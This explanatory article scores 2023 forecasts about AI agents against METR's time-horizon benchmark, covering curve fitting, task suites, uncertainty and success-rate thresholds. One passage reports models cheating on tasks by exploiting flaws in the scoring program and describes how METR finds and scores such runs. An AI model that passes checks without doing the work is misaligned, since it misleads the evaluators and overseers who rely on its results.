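# Scoring forecasts about AI agents by benchmark time horizons and by field evidence

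## What did the old forecasts claim, and what must be settled before they can be scored?

A forecast of AI progress is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, or what people will do with them, by a given date. Many recent forecasts concern agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. When the date arrives, somebody has to check whether the forecast came true, which is harder for agents than it may seem.

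Two 2025 results from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, show the difficulty. METR found that the best agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It also ran a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Suppose somebody had predicted in 2023 that agents would be doing hour-long programming jobs by 2025. A supporter could cite the first result to say the prediction came true, and a critic could cite the second to call it premature. Both would be reporting the results accurately, but each would be using a different yardstick, the measurement chosen to decide whether, and when, a forecast came true.

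A forecast is too early if its predicted date falls before the event happens, and too late if it falls after. People who expect fast progress therefore risk being too early, and those who expect slow progress risk being too late.

Four forecasts from 2023 make good test cases because they are specific and concern work that agents might do alone. They also predate METR's measurements of task length, so nobody could have worded them to fit the results.

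### Forecasts A and B: Ngo's two lists for the end of 2025

In the spring of 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted a set of predictions on Twitter and soon collected them in an essay, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023). He gave a credence of more than 50 percent to ten predictions about what neural networks would do by the end of 2025. The two that bear most directly on agents make up forecast A. The first was that neural networks would "beat any human on any computer task" of the sort that "a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes". The second was that they would "autonomously design, code and distribute whole apps (but not the most complex ones)". Other predictions included outdoing most peer reviewers and generating coherent five-minute films.

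Forecast B is the companion list of tasks that the best humans would still do better, though much more slowly. Ngo named writing novels, generating scientific breakthroughs, doing typical manual labour and, most relevant here, "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". He attached no separate probability to this list, so applying the same "more than 50 percent" to it is an assumption, though a natural one.

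The two lists can be wrong in opposite directions, so scoring only one would test only half of Ngo's view. Forecast A was too early if agents could not do the ten-minute tasks by the end of 2025, and forecast B was too late if agents were already better than the best humans at multi-day plans by then.

Ngo also built a margin of about nine months into the deadline. He wrote that he actually expected most items to take about two years, but he allowed 2.75 years because other people would apply different evaluation standards.

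Both lists were based on a framework that Ngo called t-AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that matches people across most mental work, and Ngo wanted to replace this single threshold with a scale. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when those experts get time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at answering trivia questions and recognising objects in pictures. At one hour, the tasks include sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions. At one day, they include developing new apps, negotiating business deals and reviewing scientific papers. At one month, they include founding a startup and writing a large piece of software such as an operating system. A one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything.

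Ngo chose time as the axis because he thought staying coherent over a long task was a hard problem in its own right. The longer a language model works on something, the further it drifts from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, which leaves developers with less training data.

Both *t* and the time horizon that METR later measured are lengths of human working time, not the time the AI spends, but they set different requirements for a system. A t-AGI must do better than most experts across most kinds of mental work. For a time horizon, skilled people's working times establish how long each task is, and the AI only has to complete tasks of that length at a stated success rate. METR's tasks also come mainly from software and neighbouring fields. An agent with a one-hour horizon on software tasks may therefore be far from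 a one-hour AGI, which would also have to handle work such as legal opinions and diagnoses.

People disputed from the start whether task length is the right axis. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that what the human does during the month matters a great deal. He argued that AI might soon manage a month's work summarising a 10,000-page book. But he thought language models would never manage a month's work inventing a new kind of laser sensor, because that requires building up concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, but he still expected the dates to be closer together than somebody without the framework would guess. That expectation can be tested. The more Byrnes is right, the less we can predict about one family of tasks from a horizon measured on another.

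### Forecast C: Kokotajlo's accelerating curve

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, replied under the post that he mostly agreed but differed on forecast B. He thought that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do the things it could not do by the end of 2025, although manual labour might take a year or two longer.

He asked Ngo how long multi-day coherence would take. Ngo gave an estimate he called very haphazard, starting from one-second AGI in 2023 and multiplying *t* by ten every year and a half. Counting a day as 10,000 seconds, or four factors of ten, he got six to seven years. He said more careful study might persuade him to double or halve the pace, which would put the date anywhere from about 2026 to the mid-2030s.

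Kokotajlo then wrote out both views year by year, putting a question mark beside Ngo's name because the column was his own reconstruction.

| Year | Ngo's view, as Kokotajlo reconstructed it (seconds) | Kokotajlo's guess (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | infinity ("singularity") |
| 2028 | 2,500 | |
| 2029 | 10,000 | |

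The growth in Kokotajlo's column speeds up for two reasons. He expected systems that had mastered tasks of about 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) to generalise to much longer ones with only a little more scaling and tuning. He also expected such systems to automate large parts of AI research, which would bring the next jump sooner.

Kokotajlo's figure of 100 seconds for 2025 cannot fairly be compared with METR's hour-long software tasks, though it looks far too low beside them. He explained that a length X in the table means that AI systems exist which "can do pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks of length X or less", not just at least one task of that length. A later commenter nevertheless judged that the prediction was holding up well, because measured horizons had been growing, plausibly faster than exponentially. The commenter was judging the shape of the curve. Scoring the table's values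 by Kokotajlo's definition would require evidence about nearly all intellectual work, which a software benchmark cannot provide.

Ngo's numbers pose a similar problem, since a single page gives three different task lengths for 2025. The essay put one-hour AGI "a couple of years" away, so around 2025. His rule of thumb in the comments implies more than five years for the same step, and about 25 seconds for 2025. Forecast A predicts ten-minute computer tasks by the end of that year. Part of the spread comes from the range of tasks, since ten-minute office work on a computer is much narrower than most cognitive tasks. Part of it seems to be the ordinary imprecision of an informal exchange, and a scorer should specify which statement is being scored.

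### Forecast D: the researchers' survey of autumn 2023

The fourth forecast comes from an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of the researchers its invitation reached. It asked about 39 tasks and collected about 250 estimates for each. Two of the tasks describe jobs for an agent.

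For the payment site, an AI receives a set of specifications and must "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing", including the frontend, the backend and secure payment integration, "without more input from humans". For the second task, the AI gets a one-sentence description and must "download and finetune an existing open source LLM" (large language model), also without help. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data, and here it must improve the model's score on a benchmark metric fixed beforehand. The combined forecast gave each task at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2028. Respondents put the 50 percent point for running a machine-learning study and writing a good paper about it much later, at 19 years away.

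These dates need some care, because 2028 is not the answer of a typical respondent. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, the organisers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If F₁(t), …, F_N(t) are the individual curves, each giving the probability that the task is feasible by year t, the combined forecast is

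F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N,

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half.

The framing of the questions also affected the answers. Half the respondents named years for given probabilities, and the other half named probabilities for given years. On the broadest question, when machines will outperform people at every task, the first group's forecast reached 50 percent at 17 years and the second group's at 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The gap is presumably smaller in years for tasks only a few years off, but the framing could still account for a miss of a year or two on forecast D. The sample also underrepresented researchers in industry, which was building the strongest agents. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the share of industry researchers among respondents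 was only 61 percent of their share among non-respondents.

### What the wordings leave open

None of the old forecasts stated a success rate. Forecast A is about beating people at "any" ten-minute task. A strict reading would make it false if AI failed to beat people at a single office task, while a loose reading would require only that AI win most of the time on most tasks. The word "robustly" in forecast B suggests a high success rate but doesn't give a number. The survey's payment site might count as feasible once an agent has built one, or only when an agent builds one nearly every time. Later forecasters specified the success rate. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents in the spring of 2026 estimated when an AI would reach 80 percent success on METR's benchmark for software tasks of eight hours or more. The median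 expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) gave even odds for 2028 or earlier. Those answers will leave little room for dispute when they fall due, but they cover only one benchmark.

The tasks range from a single payment website in forecast D to nearly all intellectual work in forecast C. The human comparison also varies. Forecast D has none, while one sentence of Ngo's uses two, measuring the task's length by a typical white-collar worker but requiring the AI to beat "any human". One commenter asked whether "any" meant everyone or somebody picked at random. Ngo had answered part of this for a different item on the list, where he meant that no individual could match the AI across many domains, though a specialist might still win in one. Applying that reading to the ten-minute tasks is reasonable,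 though Ngo did not do so himself.

Someone then has to judge the work. A program can check whether a fine-tuned model scores higher on the chosen benchmark. An expert has to check whether payment integration is "secure", because a site can pass every functional test and still leak card numbers. For Ngo's apps, the judge must also decide which ones are "the most complex" and therefore exempt. The result can also depend on the judge's standard, since an app may run even though no maintainer would accept it.

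The last ambiguity is whether a forecast concerns what AI is able to do or how it is actually used. Grace and colleagues addressed this explicitly by counting a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab chooses to. Forecast D is therefore easy to confirm but hard to refute. A working demonstration shows that the task is feasible and was feasible somewhat earlier, but the absence of one may only mean that no lab tried. Ngo predicted what neural networks "will" do, which most readers would take as a claim about ability, but the word "distribute" suggests apps that reach actual users.

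A forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, shows the trouble this causes. He said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. The review *2025 in AI predictions* marked this "false in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines, for example, was not a relevant metric. That may be right, but Amodei did not name a metric, so the verdict depended on which one the reviewer chose.

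### Why one miss does not refute a probability

Even after every ambiguity is settled, a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave an event a 60 percent chance, since that forecast also gave a 40 percent chance that the event would not happen. Scoring therefore needs a run of forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² across the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. A forecaster who always says 70 percent and is right seven times in ten scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better than always answering 50 percent, despite the three misses.

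This calculation can't be exact for Forecast A, because "more than 50 percent" covers everything from 51 to 99. Ngo's penalty for a miss could be anywhere from about 0.25 to nearly 1. A rougher test is to count hits. If he meant about 60 percent for each of his ten items, six hits would be expected, and the chance of all ten coming true would be under 1 percent if they were independent. Counting is easier with *hurtling through 2026*, which pairs, in each of five fields, a task given about an 80 percent chance of being achieved within the year with a harder one given about a 20 percent chance. The expected result is four hits among the easier tasks and one among the harder. One outcome, in mathematics, still proved more ambiguous than the writer had assumed.

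For the survey, the spread matters as much as the midpoint. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the probability curve instead of the median year. For the automation of all tasks or occupations, those points are a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. An agent that built the payment site in 2025 would not prove the respondents wrong, because their combined curve gave some probability to the early years. It would count against them if most of their 39 tasks became feasible for AI well before the midpoint.

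Even a long run of hits or misses can mislead, because the predictions on such lists depend on one another. Ngo's ten predictions all depend on the general pace of progress in neural networks. If that progress had stalled in 2024, most of them would have failed together, so their results carry much less information than those of ten unrelated predictions would.

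## What does a 50 percent time horizon measure?

METR's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. It includes a success rate, which the old forecasts left out. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) explains the method and credits Ngo with an earlier version of the idea.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

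METR starts by collecting tasks that a program can score. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a script that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics processor that makes a tool for testing trading strategies up to thirty times faster.

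METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean reduces the influence of a single very slow attempt.

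Next, METR runs each AI model several times on every task, using software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. METR counts each run as a success or a failure, and where a task has a continuous score, it sets a pass mark based on human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is common in the analysis of exams, to the successes and failures:

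P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The fitted values of h and b are those that best match the model's record.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its 50 percent horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes), and its 80 percent horizon is 25 minutes. Those two points determine b. At 80 percent the odds of success are four to one, so b × log₂(137/25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which gives b ≈ 0.565. The formula then predicts GPT-5's probability of success on a task of any length.

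| Task length | log₂(137/t) | Multiplied by b | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.19 | 1.80 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 1.19 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 8 hours | −1.81 | −1.02 | 26% |

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. The decline is gradual, so a model with a two-hour horizon fails some fifteen-minute tasks and completes some that take a person all day.

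The S-shaped logistic curve is a modeling choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and describes the curve as a convenient form, without claiming that it reflects how a model's reasoning breaks down. The paper also tries exponential decay, in which each extra minute a task takes a human cuts the chance of success by the same proportion. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons, but their predictions can differ a lot away from the 50 percent point. An exponential curve through GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes would predict 9 percent success on eight-hour tasks, compared with 26 percent for the logistic curve.

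When a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AIs. For 83 percent of AI-task pairs, all runs ended the same way, whereas independent runs would have produced about 60 percent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mostly on how many different tasks the suite contains.

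### What the number does not mean

Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, listed common misreadings in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note that METR published in January 2026. The hours measure human labour, and the most basic misreading is to take them as the AI's own working time. An AI that completes a task is usually several times faster than a person. The labour also has to form a single piece of work. For example, METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could share them out and solve them in parallel.

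METR also bases its task lengths on how long newcomers take. Its contractors get the same instructions as the AI and know little about the project behind a task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software that its regular maintainers had also fixed. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If that ratio held elsewhere, a job that takes an experienced employee ten minutes would count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours on METR's scale. Ngo's forecast about what a white-collar worker does in ten minutes didn't specify whether he meant a newcomer or an experienced employee.

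A horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. When METR applied the method outside software and research, horizons in mathematics were similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Kwa put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some cases, task length may not predict whether an AI succeeds. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

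A two-hour horizon does not mean that a company can hand over all work that takes up to two hours, or that doubling the horizon doubles automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer. Measuring how much faster people work with AI would require records of the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and checking results.

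Horizons of months or years are also hard to define, because most months-long human work involves other people, while METR's tasks include no back-and-forth with a human. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the job with no feedback. According to Kwa, we can't tell from the existing tasks which of these it would mean.

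### The task suites and the values since GPT-4

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench added seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The other 66, known as SWAA, are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR needed these to measure models from before 2023, which failed at almost everything longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds.

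In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced this suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the larger suite narrowed the uncertainty about the strongest models. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, fell from about fourteen and a half hours to about twelve.

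Published horizons therefore come from the original suite, from version 1.1 before the correction, or from version 1.1 after it. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, 3 hours 34 minutes on version 1.1 in METR's January table, and about three hours after the correction. The model was the same each time, but a forecast scored against the first figure may get a different result against the third.

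The table below leaves out the middle group. The later values come mainly from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee read them from METR's chart in April 2026. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals where available.

| Model | Released | Original suite | Version 1.1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | | 40 minutes |
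| o3 | April 2025 | 92 or 110 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | spring 2026 | | 16 hours or more |

The two values for o3 come from different METR documents. tdo quoted 92 minutes from the report on GPT-5, while Kwa and colleagues give 110 minutes. The difference is much smaller than the usual uncertainty in a single horizon estimate.

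To measure the speed of progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means steady exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The estimate depends heavily on the period covered and the task suite used.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
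| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4 times |
| 2024 only | Original | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| Since 2019 | Version 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

The version 1.1 figures are from METR's January release, which predates the correction. The correction should lengthen the most recent doubling time by only a few percent, because it reduced recent values by at most a fifth and the horizon had doubled about six times since early 2024. The choice of period affects the doubling time far more. People who say that horizons double "every seven months" or "every four months" may both be quoting METR correctly, the first for the period since 2019 and the second for the period since 2023.

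On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled even faster, about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. They suspected that this was partly due to the human times, which were estimates of how long a maintainer familiar with the code would need. The estimates may have understated the time needed for easier tasks more than for harder ones, which would make early models' horizons look too short and the rise since then too steep.

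### Why a single value is so uncertain

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new sample of task families, tasks and runs from the existing ones, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the estimated horizon varies. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Historically, the error has been about a factor of two in each direction, and it has grown as models have approached the limit of the task suite.

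The uncertainty grows near the limit because METR can't pin down the length at which a model fails half the time without enough tasks that the model usually fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence of where its success rate would drop, and the interval stretched to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein told readers that the group "really" meant it when it called the measurement extremely noisy. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

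METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less and that METR would have to build much longer ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that the model had reached the upper edge of the range. Its result of "16 hours or more" is therefore best read as a lower bound.

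*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next round of measurements. The updated chart includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on the update's open-ended tasks, which call for judgment.

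Human times are harder to measure for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no valid measured time for 29 percent of the tasks in version 1.1. For these tasks, which include most of the longer ones, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Measuring the time for each long task would require paying several skilled people for days of work, and some of them would fail.

Even the measured times depend on debatable choices. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. METR left the failures out of the task times because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But when somebody gives up after six hours, that is some evidence the task takes longer, and counting it would lengthen the measured times. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise them by about 25 percent. The choice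 of people also matters, since top engineers would be faster. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes this a central complaint. It calls the human sample exceedingly small and biased towards the researchers' peers, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

Witkin's criticism is a serious problem for estimating whether a model's horizon is three hours or six, but it matters less for estimating the speed of progress. If everyone METR hired took twice as long as they should have, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

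METR also has to choose how to count runs in which a model cheats, meaning that it passes an automatic test without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches its runs for cheating with language models and keywords, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding whether to change the score. This choice can matter as much as any of the statistics. In an invented case, a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves three honestly, passes three by cheating and fails four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if it counts as success, and 43 percent if METR drops those three tasks. If the model's curve were as steep as GPT-5's and these tasks alone fixed its position, the corresponding horizons would be about 3, 13 and 6 hours.

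Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring what a model will do when given a task. It may understate what the model could do without cheating, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without one. Most of the old forecasts don't specify whether they are about what a model will do or what it could do.

### One tenfold rise may be much easier than another

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 using METR's data on 228 tasks. They first estimated how hard each task was for AI from which of the 26 systems had solved it. Then they modeled how that difficulty changed with human time, replacing METR's straight line with a curve that could bend but never slope downwards.

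The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. A small improvement in a model can therefore move its horizon across most of that interval. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

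The re-analysis tested whether the bend was just a better fit to noise by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. It scored the predictions on twelve measures, including Brier scores, and both new models beat the straight-line version on all twelve. The advantage came mainly from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's confidence interval. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the re-analysis barely changes the figures for 2026.

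The flat stretch does change how we should read the rise in measured horizon from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 for o1. Much of that rise crossed the flat stretch, so the models may have improved less than a tenfold increase suggests. Two of the old forecasts also name lengths in or near this stretch. Ngo named ten-minute tasks, and Kokotajlo expected 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) for 2026. If tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard for AI, it should reach a 50 percent success rate on both at nearly the same date. The straight-line version would place those dates about 16 months apart at METR's long-run doubling time. On software tasks, at least, a forecast of 5 minutes was therefore almost the same prediction as a forecast of 25.

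Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that METR's published values, when put on the same scale, almost perfectly match their own estimates of each system's general ability. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. It's uncertain whether that will continue, because the suite has no tasks beyond 30 hours and the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten again or become steeper among longer tasks.

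### Why METR trusts the slope more

Kwa trusts the long-run growth rate much more than the horizon of any particular model, because most of the error is shared across models. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones makes every model look better. This raises all the horizons together and hardly changes the slope of the trend. The tasks also range from seconds to many hours, a factor of about 10,000, so it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

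This is useful for scoring forecasts because an error in a horizon can be converted into an error in a date. If METR's value is wrong by a factor of two, the date when AI reached a given task length is wrong by one doubling time, which is about seven months at the long-run rate and three at the rate since 2024. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, but it covers only 3.7 doublings, or between eleven months and a little over two years, depending on the rate. A forecast that missed by five years would still be clearly wrong, but one that missed by six months would be indistinguishable from a correct one.

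Predictions depend much more on the choice of slope. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that started at Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubled every 131 days would reach the same length in mid-2027. The future trend may not be exponential. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AI able to do everything people do would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. In a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing how quickly that happens moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

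The slope is also less certain for recent years than for the whole period. The slope since 2024 is based on fewer models, and their horizons depend more on long tasks than those of earlier models. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that the human completion times for most of those tasks are estimates, so a consistent error in them could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

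## How much changes if an agent must succeed four times in five, or nearly always?

METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. It reads this figure off the same fitted curve as the 50 percent horizon, so the relation that gave GPT-5's b, b × log₂(h₅₀ / h₈₀) = ln 4, rearranges to

h₈₀ = h₅₀ × 2^(−ln 4 / b).

A flatter curve has a smaller b, and its 80 percent horizon lies further below its 50 percent horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on the original suite the model had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is about 10.7, which implies a b of about 0.41, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was twice as long as that of GPT-5, which was released three months earlier, but its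 80 percent horizon was only two minutes longer than GPT-5's 25 minutes.

The results differ on the newer suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values taken from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The ratios in the last column are calculated from those values.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes (21 to 105) | 6.0 |
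| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes (32 to 132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes (27 to 170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes (52 to 159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes (24 to 109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (1.6 to 6.7 hours) | 5.6 |

METR doesn't trust values above 16 hours, so the ratio of Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon to its 80 percent horizon can only be said to be at least 5.2. For Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon hardly moved between the two suites, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled. Between those suites, METR had changed the tasks and corrected its fitting method. The required success rate can also change which model ranks higher. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 percent horizon, though the intervals overlap so much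 that the second difference may be chance.

### Turning a ratio into a delay

A ratio between two yardsticks is easier to use for scoring forecasts once it becomes a number of months. Let R be the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon. On the day the 50 percent horizon reaches some length L, the 80 percent horizon is only L/R, and it has to double log₂ R times before it reaches L as well. Therefore

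delay = doubling time × log₂ R.

The original ratio for Opus 4.5 equals 3.4 doublings, which would take about 14 months if horizons double every four months and 24 months if they double every seven. The newer ratio of 6.0 equals 2.6 doublings, which would take about 10 months at the faster rate and 18 at the slower.

The rule assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. If the 50 percent horizon instead doubled every four months and the 80 percent horizon only every six, a ratio of 6 would grow to 24 in two years, and the delay would grow from about 16 months to about 28.

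Past results fit the simple version fairly well. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about three hours in August 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about three hours at 80 percent in spring 2026, roughly eight months later. In December 2024, o1 had a 50 percent horizon of 40 minutes, and Opus 4.5 had passed 40 minutes at 80 percent by November 2025, eleven months later. Given the width of the uncertainty intervals, both gaps are compatible with the ten months the rule predicts at the faster doubling time.

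The same arithmetic works for any two measures that keep a constant ratio. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues, which is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or a delay of nine months to two and a half years depending on the growth rate. If two such corrections are independent, their ratios multiply, so their delays add. Some ratios are far larger than any in the table. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the time horizon for 80 percent success at about nine minutes for Google's own research work and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI's.

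### One curve, two readings

The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve as the 50 percent horizon, so it isn't a second measurement that confirms the first. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, its position and its steepness, and every success or failure in the suite affects both. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR called the 80 percent horizon "kind of an afterthought." METR also pointed out that a model that gets better at tasks it completes only one time in five can, perversely, end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon, because the new successes flatten the curve.

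Failures on easy tasks also distort the fitted curve. The fitting method penalizes a failure more when the curve predicted a higher chance of success. The penalty is 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) if the predicted chance was 99.9 percent, and 2.3 if it was 90 percent. Models do occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the fit with the lowest total penalty is a flatter curve that predicts a lower chance of success on easy tasks.

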